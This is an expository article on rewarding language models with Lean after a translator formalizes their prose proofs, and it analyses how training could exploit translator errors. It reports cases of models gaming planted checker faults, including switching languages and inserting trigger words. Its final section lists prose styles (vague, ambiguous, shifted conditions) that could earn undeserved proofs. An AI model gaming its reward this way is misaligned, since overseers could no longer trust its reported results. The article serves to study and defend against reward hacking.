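# Can a language model learn to exploit the translator when Lean checks its written mathematics for reward?

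## How a translator and Lean turn written mathematics into a reward

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Lean is both a formal language and a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Researchers have begun to combine autoformalization with Lean to train language models. One model writes a solution in English, a neural network translates it into Lean, and the training program rewards the first model when Lean accepts the result. Lean's check is nearly infallible, but the translator can make mistakes, and training pushes the first model towards whatever earns the reward, whether or not it is good mathematics.

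### Why written proofs need something other than an answer key

Most training on mathematics uses problems with a known final answer and rewards the model when its answer matches. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, points out that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and that theorem-proving problems often have no final number to compare.

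Human experts can grade a proof, but slowly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tests models on olympiad problems, treats expert grading as the gold standard but notes that its cost and time limit research at scale. Marking individual steps takes even more work. PRM800K, a set of human-marked solutions to short problems, needed about 800,000 step labels, according to Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) in *LeanPRM*.

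One alternative is to have another language model grade the proofs. Shao and colleagues train a verifier that gives each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and use its score as the reward. Because this verifier is entirely a neural network, its approval doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. Another alternative is to have the model write Lean directly, as in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), where the reward comes from Lean alone. This removes the risk of mistranslation, but few people read Lean, and small models write it badly. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Chen, Zhou and Zhang asked models with 7 billion parameters to write Lean code after their ordinary reasoning. Only a small fraction of the code compiled, and the code that did compile relied on generic automation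 and matched the reasoning poorly.

A separate translator lets the model keep writing prose while a formal checker still runs the final test. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models with this kind of reward in *JURY-RL*.

### From a solution to a verdict

A small example is the problem of finding the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11 for integer x. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + 2, so the smallest value is 2, at x = 3.

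The model in training, called the policy, reads the problem and writes a solution that ends in the answer 2. The translator then receives the problem and some or all of the solution, and writes Lean code. In the simplest case, the code is a single statement that x² − 6x + 11 is at least 2 for every integer x and equals 2 for some integer x.

Lean next checks that the statement is well formed. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), the program writes "by sorry" in place of the proof ("sorry" is Lean's placeholder), and Lean reports whether the rest makes sense as code. This catches errors such as a misspelled library name or an operation applied to the wrong sort of object, but it doesn't catch a false statement.

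In some systems, another language model then checks the Lean code for consistency with the original text. The prompt in JURY-RL requires an exact match, with "no automatic corrections or completions". *FaithSieve* (2026) checks proofs one step at a time. Its checker scores each translated step on separate criteria, including the order of the quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") and whether an assumption in the text is still an assumption in the code. A step passes only if its total score and its critical scores clear a threshold.

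If the code passes, a prover, which is a model or search procedure that writes formal proofs, tries to prove it, and Lean checks each attempt. Attempts take computing time, so designers limit them. JURY-RL allows its translator up to eight tries and its prover up to sixteen. In the simplest scheme, the policy gets a reward of 1 for a proof within the limit and 0 for a failure at any stage. Designers can also give partial rewards. In their work on logic puzzles, Chen, Zhou and Zhang gave 1.0 for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer with an unverified step and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

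### From a verdict to a changed model

The policy writes its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token with some probability. Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to adjust the policy's parameters, making the choices that led to well-rewarded answers more probable and those that led to badly rewarded answers less probable.

Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, judges "well rewarded" by comparing answers to the same problem. The policy writes a group of answers; LeanPRM and JURY-RL both use groups of eight. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

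Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, s is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage then applies to every token in the answer. A positive one makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. A cap limits how much credit a single update can give for shifting a token's probability, and a penalty holds the policy near the model it started from.

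Suppose two of the eight answers earn 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one answer earns 1, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so training reinforces rarer successes more strongly. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

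The update does not depend on why an answer succeeded. If the translator corrected a mistake in the answer, the update reinforces that mistake, and the wording around it, just as strongly. One such accident would probably have little lasting effect over thousands of updates, but wording that reliably causes the same mistranslation would be reinforced repeatedly.

### What Lean's acceptance establishes

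Lean's acceptance of a proof means exactly that the proof proves the formal statement. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, this assurance comes from the kernel, a minimal core program that only checks proofs. The kernel checks the results of Lean's automated proof methods, called tactics, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The manual's page *Validating a Lean Proof* adds that the proof must not depend on "sorry" anywhere, or on extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. For proofs from sources that might cheat, including unreviewed AI output, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment and can check it with several independently written kernels.

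The check has failed on occasion. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers released *Lean 4.32.2* to fix a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, true or false, even under comparator. Exploiting the bug required deliberately crafted code, which a policy that writes only English cannot supply directly.

The more serious limit is that Lean can check a proof of a formal statement but, as the manual warns, cannot check whether the statement is the one its author meant. Comparator checks a proof against a reference file containing the theorem, so its verdict is useful only if that file is correct. In the reward loop, the translator writes this file anew for each problem or answer, and no person inspects it. Writing such a statement can be hard even for people. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that a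 team of expert mathematicians needed a month to write the Lean statement, without the proof, of one intermediate theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formalization of recent research.

The small problem shows how a wrong answer can come with a valid proof. Suppose the translator declares x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of an integer. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 9 − 18 is 0. The formal expression then equals 11 for every x from 0 to 6 and is larger after that. Lean will accept a proof that the smallest value is 11, and the correct answer, 2, can't be proved. The code compiles and Lean has worked as it should. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that Lean verifies that a declaration is well typed but cannot check whether it states what the user intended.

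A translation can misstate the written mathematics in many other ways and still compile. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the instructions its system gives to a translating model, which warn against three of them: weakening a hypothesis, replacing the claim with a weaker corollary, and choosing definitions that leave nothing to prove, such as a claim about every member of an empty collection.

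### Faithful and charitable translation

A faithful translation is Lean code that means what the text means, errors included. A charitable translation repairs the text, completes it or reads it in the most favourable way. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) needed faithful translation because it checks undergraduates' written proofs, and if the software silently repairs a flawed argument, the student never finds out that it was flawed. In a reward loop, the same repair would reward the policy for the flawed argument.

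A translator is often expected to repair the argument it translates. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, a correct Lean version of the theorem already exists, and the machine uses an English proof as a guide to writing a formal proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the machine must translate a mathematical text as it stands. Repairing the argument helps when the aim is a formal proof, but it defeats the purpose of checking whether the text is right. The paper describes giving ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) a wrong English proof of a true theorem. The model produced a correct Lean proof that compiled, which confirmed the theorem, but the English proof was still wrong.

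Feedback from Lean probably makes this worse. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted to collect real mistakes, so they had a model write each English step with its Lean counterpart and never showed it Lean's response. They reasoned that a model that could see the response would repair its mistakes or give up.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when the system rewards text that is wrong or does not prove its claim. A false rejection occurs when it withholds the reward from correct text. Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the system accepts.

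Any stage can produce a false rejection. The translator may write malformed code or turn a true statement into a false one, the consistency check may reject a good translation, and the prover may run out of attempts. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not treat a missing proof as evidence of a wrong answer. An audit in LeanPRM supports this. When a Lean proof first failed for a formal reason, such as applying a lemma whose formal conditions did not hold, a second model judged the corresponding English step sound in 77% to 93% of cases, depending on the kind of failure.

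False acceptance can happen in fewer ways. Malformed code cannot cause it and, kernel bugs aside, neither can an invalid formal proof. A wrong answer gets through only if the translation differs from the text in a way that favours the answer, and the consistency check, if there is one, misses the difference. In practice this can happen easily. Bourigault and colleagues ran a translator with 7 billion parameters on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Lean proved a candidate answer for only 28% of the problems, and when the researchers read the proofs by hand, they found about 43% faithful to the problem. The others proved something true but irrelevant, or a triviality of the form X = X, which Lean would also accept for a wrong answer.

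False rejections withhold reward from correct answers, which mostly slows learning if they are spread evenly across writing styles. If they are more common in some styles than others, they also push the policy towards text that translates easily, which may be harmless. False acceptances directly reward incorrect mathematics.

### How much of the text the translator sees

Suppose the policy solves the small problem like this:

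1. x² − 6x + 11 = (x + 3)² + 2.
2. A square is never negative, so the expression is at least 2.
3. At x = −3 the square is zero, so the expression takes the value 2. The answer is 2.

The sign in step 1 is wrong, and at x = −3 the expression equals 38. The final answer is still correct.

With answer-only checking, the translator receives only the problem and the answer, "2". The Lean statement is true, the prover proves it, and the solution earns full reward without any check of its argument. JURY-RL works this way, sending the translator only the question and the answer that most of the policy's attempts agree on. Accepting the solution is fine if the goal is right answers, but if the goal is sound proofs, it is a false acceptance that even a perfect translator would not prevent.

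Step-level checking translates each step into a separate Lean statement. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose the best of several solutions, not to train a model. When a step transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the goal. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the translation succeeded but no proof was found. In the example, step 1 becomes the claim that x² − 6x + 11 equals (x + 3)² + 2 for every integer x. This is false (at x = 1 the sides are 6 and 18), so no proof is found and the policy loses the reward. If the translator writes x − 3 where the text has x + 3, the statement becomes true and the step passes.

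Even with faithful translation, verified steps may not form a complete proof. Chen, Zhou and Zhang caution that the formal pieces may not cover all of the reasoning. A strong prover can also prove a step that the text merely asserts, so the policy is rewarded for the step and learns that it need not justify it.

With whole-proof checking, the translator receives the entire solution and writes a complete Lean proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses this set-up, with separate prompts for judging whether the formal statement matches the English one and whether the formal proof matches the English proof. A faithful translation of the example contains the false identity as an intermediate claim, and Lean rejects it. A charitable translation corrects the sign, or replaces all three steps with a Lean tactic that proves the inequality. Lean accepts the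 result in either case, and the wrong written proof earns full reward. To prevent this, the consistency check has to compare two arguments line by line, which is much harder than comparing two statements.

In every set-up, the policy can influence the translator only through the text the translator receives. It cannot edit the Lean code, raise the prover's budget or alter the kernel. When only the final answer is checked, that text is a few characters long, which leaves little room for manipulation but also leaves the reasoning unchecked. When the whole proof is checked, the text may run to pages, and the policy chooses the notation, which terms to define or leave vague, and where to put "for every" in a sentence. Training can find choices that increase the reward by trial and error, without any plan to deceive.

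## What theory predicts when training meets a translator that errs

The translator samples its output, so the same text y from the policy can produce different Lean code on each run of the checking pipeline, and the prover may succeed on one version and run out of attempts on another. The expected reward for y is the probability r(y) that a run ends with a proof Lean accepts. Most of what theory can predict about exploitation follows from how r(y) varies across the texts the policy can write.

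### Deserved and undeserved acceptance

A run can end in acceptance with a faithful translation or with an unfaithful one, so

r(y) = d(y) + u(y)

where d(y) is the probability that the translation is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, and u(y) is the probability that the translation misstates the text and Lean accepts the proof anyway. For a wrong text d(y) is zero, kernel bugs aside, because a faithful translation carries the mistake into Lean, where no proof of it exists. Whatever a wrong text earns is therefore u(y). A correct text can earn both kinds of reward, since Lean also accepts trivial mistranslations of correct answers.

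For whole proofs, a faithful translation must preserve the argument as well as the theorem. If the text skips a hard step and the prover supplies it, the acceptance belongs in u(y), even when every formal statement matches its English counterpart. Training uses only the sum r(y), so it does not distinguish this acceptance from a faithful one.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Take the simplest case first. Every wrong text has the same chance ρ₊ of false acceptance, and every correct text has the same chance ρ₋ of false rejection. Write c = 1 for a correct text and c = 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, give the expected reward as

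E[reward] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·c

GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constant ρ₊ cancels, leaving the true signal c multiplied by J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which statisticians call Youden's index. A pipeline that accepts 60% of correct texts and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, so the reward still favours correct text, but half as strongly as it would without errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers the policy gives to a problem, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward, then on average

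dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, p falls towards zero and the errors only slow training, which needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. When J is negative, the policy unlearns. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, flipped some of its rewards at random, and saw the direction of learning change at J = 0, as the equation predicts.

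The claim that errors change only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training. With a fixed budget, a slower run ends with a worse model, and false acceptances do somewhat more harm than false rejections. In Gupta and Joshi's tabulation of the same experiments, at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. They also cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only a delay. So the theoretical result is a good first approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that errors will only slow training.

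The equation also gives dp/dt = 0 at p = 1, where the policy never solves the problem, so p stays at 1. Reinforcement learning can make a correct solution more common only if the policy sometimes writes one.

### Errors that depend on style

"Random" here means only that u(y) is the same for all wrong texts, not that the translator's output on a given text is unpredictable. A neural translator's errors are unlikely to be random in this sense, because some notations and phrasings will cause more errors than others.

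Once u(y) varies, GRPO spreads any style of wrong proof that Lean accepts more often than the average for the problem. For example, Lean might accept one style of wrong proof 20% of the time. On a problem the policy solves half the time, with 60% of the correct proofs accepted, the average is about 31% and the style becomes less common. On a problem the policy never solves, the average might be 3%, and the same style earns by far the most reward of anything the policy can write. The danger is therefore mostly in hard problems, which are also where a laboratory would most want a proof checker, since it has no other way to grade the answers.

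Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested style-dependent errors on a task where they knew every correct answer. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimals, and planted faults in the checker. Random errors delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers written in English also delayed it. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. After getting around the rule in these ways, both models learned the arithmetic.

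False acceptances did more damage. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy switched to writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, instead of only adding the word. The researchers explain the difference by "conditional advantage", the average true quality of texts containing the trigger relative to other texts for the same problem. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value faded.

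The checker's starting error rate poorly predicted how training would turn out. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, training reached a plateau. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final model was worse.

These experiments began with models that already solved about a fifth of the problems. On a problem with no correct answers, every text has the same true quality, so conditional advantage is zero for every trigger and nothing in the true signal counteracts the exploit. The experiments also used planted faults, which are easier to find than natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of programming rewards, used real test suites that accept some wrong programs, and found that training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed. Rad and colleagues'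 equation predicts this for a checker with J above zero. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance.

### The best policy under a penalty

The preceding arguments concern the direction of training. To find out how far it can go, one needs the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the new policy's texts of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Training with a penalty of strength β tries to maximize

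average reward − β × divergence = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The maximum has an exact form. Define a policy π\* by

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

objective = β log Z − β × (divergence of π from π\*)

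The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Post-training researchers use this result routinely. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes the solution as an exponential tilt of the base model, and Rad and colleagues derive the same formula for a single training step.

The tilt multiplies the relative odds of any two texts by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their acceptance probabilities. A text's correctness affects this factor only through its acceptance probability.

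Now apply it to a problem the policy cannot solve. The numbers in this example are invented. Of the policy's attempts, 95% are precise wrong proofs, in which each step is definite enough for the translator to render it and for Lean to reject it. Lean accepts 2% of these. The other 5% are vague wrong proofs, which leave the translator room to supply a reading that works, and Lean accepts 20% of them. Before training, the pipeline accepts 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9% of the attempts. At β = 0.05 the weights are

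precise: 0.95 × exp(0.02/0.05) = 0.95 × 1.49 = 1.42

vague: 0.05 × exp(0.20/0.05) = 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73

so the vague share is 2.73/(1.42 + 2.73), or about 66%. Other penalties give other shares.

| Penalty β | Vague share of output | Texts accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2.9% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 4.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 13.8% | 0 |
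| 0.02 | 99.8% | 20.0% | 0 |

At β = 0.05, the reward rises almost fivefold. The share of vague proofs also grows abruptly as the penalty falls. Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubles that share to a quarter of the output, and halving it again raises it to two thirds.

GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty on such problems. When one text in a group of eight earns the reward, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the differences triple and a β of 0.15 acts roughly like 0.05 in the table. But at the start about four in five groups would contain no accepted text and cause no update, so the drift would begin slowly.

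The prediction changes if the policy can occasionally solve the problem. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a correct proof and Lean accepts 60% of those. At β = 0.05 the optimum puts about 97% of the probability on correct proofs, because exp(0.6/0.05) is more than 160,000. But an accepted correct proof turns up in only about one group in 200, while an accepted vague one turns up in about one group in 13, so training moves towards vague proofs long before it has seen many accepted correct ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes this as a kind of reward error separate from ordinary exploitation, in which training can stall near a bad output whose reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best output.

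The worse case in that paper's classification is a bad output that earns more than the best correct one. A translator can cause this through false rejections alone. If correct proofs of the hard problem are long, and the translator and prover accept only 10% of them, then at every value of β training favors vague wrong proofs that are accepted 20% of the time. At β = 0.05, correct proofs would remain below 0.2% of the output. Judging a pipeline therefore requires comparing, for each problem, the acceptance rate of correct proofs with that of the wrong style accepted most often, because average precision does not show the difference.

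The formula treats each problem separately and lets the policy choose any distribution over texts, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every problem. Vagueness learned on unsolvable problems would probably spread to others, and the correct signal from easy problems would probably reduce it somewhat. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger. It also describes an optimum, and training usually stops before reaching it.

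### What work on learned reward models adds

Researchers studied the general problem years before anyone used Lean to reward written mathematics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against the proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

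The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slopes to zero gives peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond these peaks, more optimization makes the answers worse while the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the first curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

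Larger proxies and more data let the policy move further before the gold score declined. A larger policy did not over-optimize more. In their runs, a divergence penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. They warn that this may be sensitive to training settings.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies one, in which the true gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Here K is the divergence the policy is allowed, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Raising K above about log M adds no gain and risks a decline, so each extra unit of safe divergence requires about 2.7 times as much data. The law closely fitted tests with a 70-billion-parameter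 gold model.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses "catastrophic Goodhart", in which a proxy occasionally produces enormous scores. A policy can then raise its average proxy score without limit while its divergence stays tiny, so the divergence penalty does not prevent the exploitation.

Some of this still applies when Lean checks the output of a learned translator. The translator is an imperfect neural network, the policy optimizes against it, and the policy's text drifts from the kind of text the translator was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to this kind of drift.

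Other assumptions also fail, mostly in ways that make Lean's reward harder to exploit than a reward model's. A reward model gives every answer some score, and almost any change in wording may raise it. In the Lean pipeline, a wrong text earns reward only when it is mistranslated into something provable, so far fewer texts can exploit the reward. The catastrophic case also cannot arise, because an acceptance probability never exceeds 1. Even with that limit, at β = 0.05 the tilt can still favour one text over another by a factor of up to exp(20), about 485 million.

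The fitted curves do not transfer, because they describe a proxy trained on gold labels. The translator trains on pairs of English and Lean, and its training data may include no labelled wrong proofs. There is also no reason to expect a peak on every problem. The tilted policy gets better as β shrinks where correct proofs earn more reward than any wrong style, but it may get worse from the first step where they earn less. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their laws would hold for a policy that deliberately manipulates its proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, but policies are far more capable now.

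### What theorems about translation establish

So far u(y) has been a given number. Two papers from 2026 examine why it is above zero and whether better checks could lower it.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* traces mistranslation to a loop that many systems use. The translator proposes Lean code, Lean checks it, and the translator revises until Lean accepts. Nothing in the stopping rule depends on the text, so when the written argument is wrong, the only way out of the loop is a different argument. Repetition adds to the effect. If a single attempt has a 2.5% chance of an undeserved acceptance, and the pipeline makes eight independent attempts and keeps any success, the chance rises to 18%. (Again, the 2.5% is invented.)

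The loop causes mismatches even in high-quality work. OpenAI published both a written paper and Lean code for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One lemma in the paper controls the output using four additional derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so Lean's acceptance doesn't confirm the lemma as written.

The paper's most instructive example is a short text that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and observes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every n, then no smallest number exists and r is undefined. A natural translation uses Lean's function for the least element of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean then takes n = 0 and r = 1 without raising an error, and accepts a proof of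 the identity even though the n in the text does not exist.

The paper builds a theorem from this example. No algorithm can correctly decide whether n exists for every polynomial with integer coefficients in ten or more variables, even with an imaginary oracle that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The proof uses the classical result that polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of any computer program, so deciding whether n exists amounts to deciding whether a program fails to stop on some input. A second theorem repeats the construction with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" and produces ambiguities at every finite level of difficulty. These theorems are the basis for the paper's slogan that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

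The mathematics is sound, but it bears less on training than the slogan suggests. The theorem concerns a translator that must correctly give, for every input, either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. A translator used for reward can decline to answer. It could also write the existence of n as a condition for the prover to establish. The text would then earn nothing if n does not exist, though it would also be wrongly rejected if n exists but nobody can prove it. The paper's notion of faithfulness does not allow this option, and that is its most debatable assumption. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not estimate how often a translator errs on ordinary mathematics. The example with the missing minimum is more worrying than the theorem, because it shows a specific and repeatable way to get a proof from an empty definition.

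The other paper is about checks. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyse a loop in which a model drafts Lean code, Lean and several language-model judges inspect it, and the model revises until every check passes or the budget runs out. Their main quantity is the pass-but-wrong rate w, the fraction of problems on which the loop returns code that passes every check but is not a faithful, proved translation. Let c be the fraction on which it returns correct code. Now add another check, which rejects a share f of the correct results and lets through a share m of the wrong ones. If both loops face the same sequence of drafts, the new rate satisfies

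m·w ≤ new rate ≤ w + c·f

With w = 10%, c = 70%, f = 5% and m = 30%, the new rate lies between 3% and 13.5%. An extra check can therefore make things worse, because when it wrongly rejects a good draft, the loop continues and a bad draft may pass later.

For the reward question, the theorem has a special case that Xu and colleagues do not discuss but that follows directly. If the source text is wrong, no faithful translation of it has a proof, so c is zero and the upper bound is just w. Adding a check then cannot increase the acceptance of wrong text, as long as the drafts stay the same. How much the check helps depends on m, which varies widely. In small human-annotated samples, the judge that compares each formal statement with its source missed 73% of unfaithful statements on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, and 10% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Even so, removing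 that judge raised the pass-but-wrong rate on ProofNet from 9.0% to 15.2%.

Another theorem covers good translations that become bad during revision. This can happen only if a check wrongly rejects the good version and then no judge guards against the kind of change made, the responsible judge misses it, or the loop ranks progress with the prover above the judges' warnings. The researchers traced five such cases in the Lean experiments, and ranking the prover first caused three of them. A loop that does this drifts towards charitable translation, even with judges in place.

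All these bounds hold for a fixed collection of source texts and a fixed series of drafts. In reinforcement learning the source texts change during training, and Xu and colleagues leave that case to future work. In the invented example above, the pipeline accepted 20% of vague proofs and 2% of precise ones throughout training. Its overall false-acceptance rate rose from 2.9% to 13.8% only because the policy wrote different proofs. A test of the pipeline before training would have measured the lower rate accurately. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a similar result for a language model that grades answers without a key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

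## How prose could earn a proof it does not deserve

At least four kinds of writing could lead the translator to produce a provable statement that does not match the text: vague prose, ambiguous prose, prose whose conditions change in translation, and prose in a style that suits the translator. Except where a source is named, the examples below are invented, with Lean code that a translator could plausibly write. They show that each kind of writing could cause a mistranslation, but not how often it would do so with a real translator.

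### Vague prose

> Claim. If x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. Proof. This follows by a standard argument.

The text gives no argument, but a translator whose task is to produce a complete Lean proof can find one itself:

```lean
theorem claim (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (by linarith : (0:ℝ) ≤ x + 1) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))]
```

The last line supplies the key fact that (x + 1)(x − 1)², which equals the polynomial, is never negative when x ≥ −1. The tactic nlinarith does the algebra. Lean accepts the proof because the theorem is true and the proof has no gaps, so the policy is rewarded even though the translator did all the mathematics.

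The inequality is true and comes from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, where ChatGPT-6 turned a wrong written proof of it into a correct Lean proof. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. A vague proof is safer for the policy because it contains no false factorization that a faithful translator could carry into Lean or a consistency check could detect.

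When the policy can't prove a theorem, writing "by a standard argument" passes whenever the prover can prove the theorem without help, while a detailed but wrong attempt can still fail at its false step. If the prover always succeeds, every attempt may earn the same reward, and if it never does, a vague attempt earns nothing. The pressure towards vague writing is therefore strongest on theorems the prover proves only some of the time.

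A vague proof can earn undeserved credit for a true theorem, but a false theorem can pass only if its statement is vague enough for the translator to change it into a true one. Without the condition x ≥ −1, for example, the claim is false because the polynomial is −9 at x = −2. It could still pass if the text said "for x in the usual range" and the translator picked a range that works.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* tested whether translators fill gaps in a proof by deleting the justification of one step and keeping its conclusion. To count as faithful, a translation had to leave that conclusion unproved, so that the gap stayed visible. Even a one-line tactic that filled the gap counted as a failure. Most of the translators tested usually filled it.

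Similarly, when students using LeanSide wrote the conclusion as their last step without a full argument, the prover could sometimes justify it for them. To catch this, Guo and colleagues give each course problem a list of lemmas from its marking scheme, and the system treats a student's proof as incomplete if the prover needs more than two of them to finish it. A reward loop could use the same check, but it would need a list for every training problem, and people still had to inspect LeanSide's lists.

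Step-level checking leaves this route open too, since a strong prover can fill in an asserted step. With answer-only checking the argument doesn't matter, but the answer itself can be empty. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* gives the example of a problem that asks for all real x with x² = 4. The answer "the set of all real x with x² = 4" leads to this:

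```lean
example : {x : ℝ | x^2 = 4} = {x : ℝ | x^2 = 4} := rfl
```

The translation is faithful and the claim is true, so even a perfect translator would let the non-answer through. In the paper, the prover fills in the answer, and the researchers block this shortcut by letting the prover propose only integers and finite decimals. A policy could write the same non-answer in words.

A policy would not need to discover phrases like "clearly" and "by a standard argument" through trial and reward. Human mathematics is full of them, and a policy that has learned from it already writes them when reward training begins.

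### Ambiguous prose

> Let aₙ = n for n = 0, 1, 2, … Each term is bounded by a constant, so the sequence has a convergent subsequence.

The conclusion is false, because the terms grow without limit. But "each term is bounded by a constant" can become either of two Lean statements:

```lean
∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n : ℕ, a n ≤ C   -- uniform: one constant for all terms
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ C : ℝ, a n ≤ C   -- termwise: a constant for each term
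```

The termwise statement holds for every sequence whatever, because C can be the term itself:

```lean
theorem termwise (a : ℕ → ℝ) : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ C : ℝ, a n ≤ C :=
  fun n => ⟨a n, le_refl (a n)⟩
```

The uniform statement is false for aₙ = n, and Lean can prove that it is false:

```lean
theorem not_uniform : ¬ ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n : ℕ, (n : ℝ) ≤ C := by
  rintro ⟨C, h⟩
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := exists_nat_gt C
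  exact absurd (h n) (not_le.mpr hn)
```

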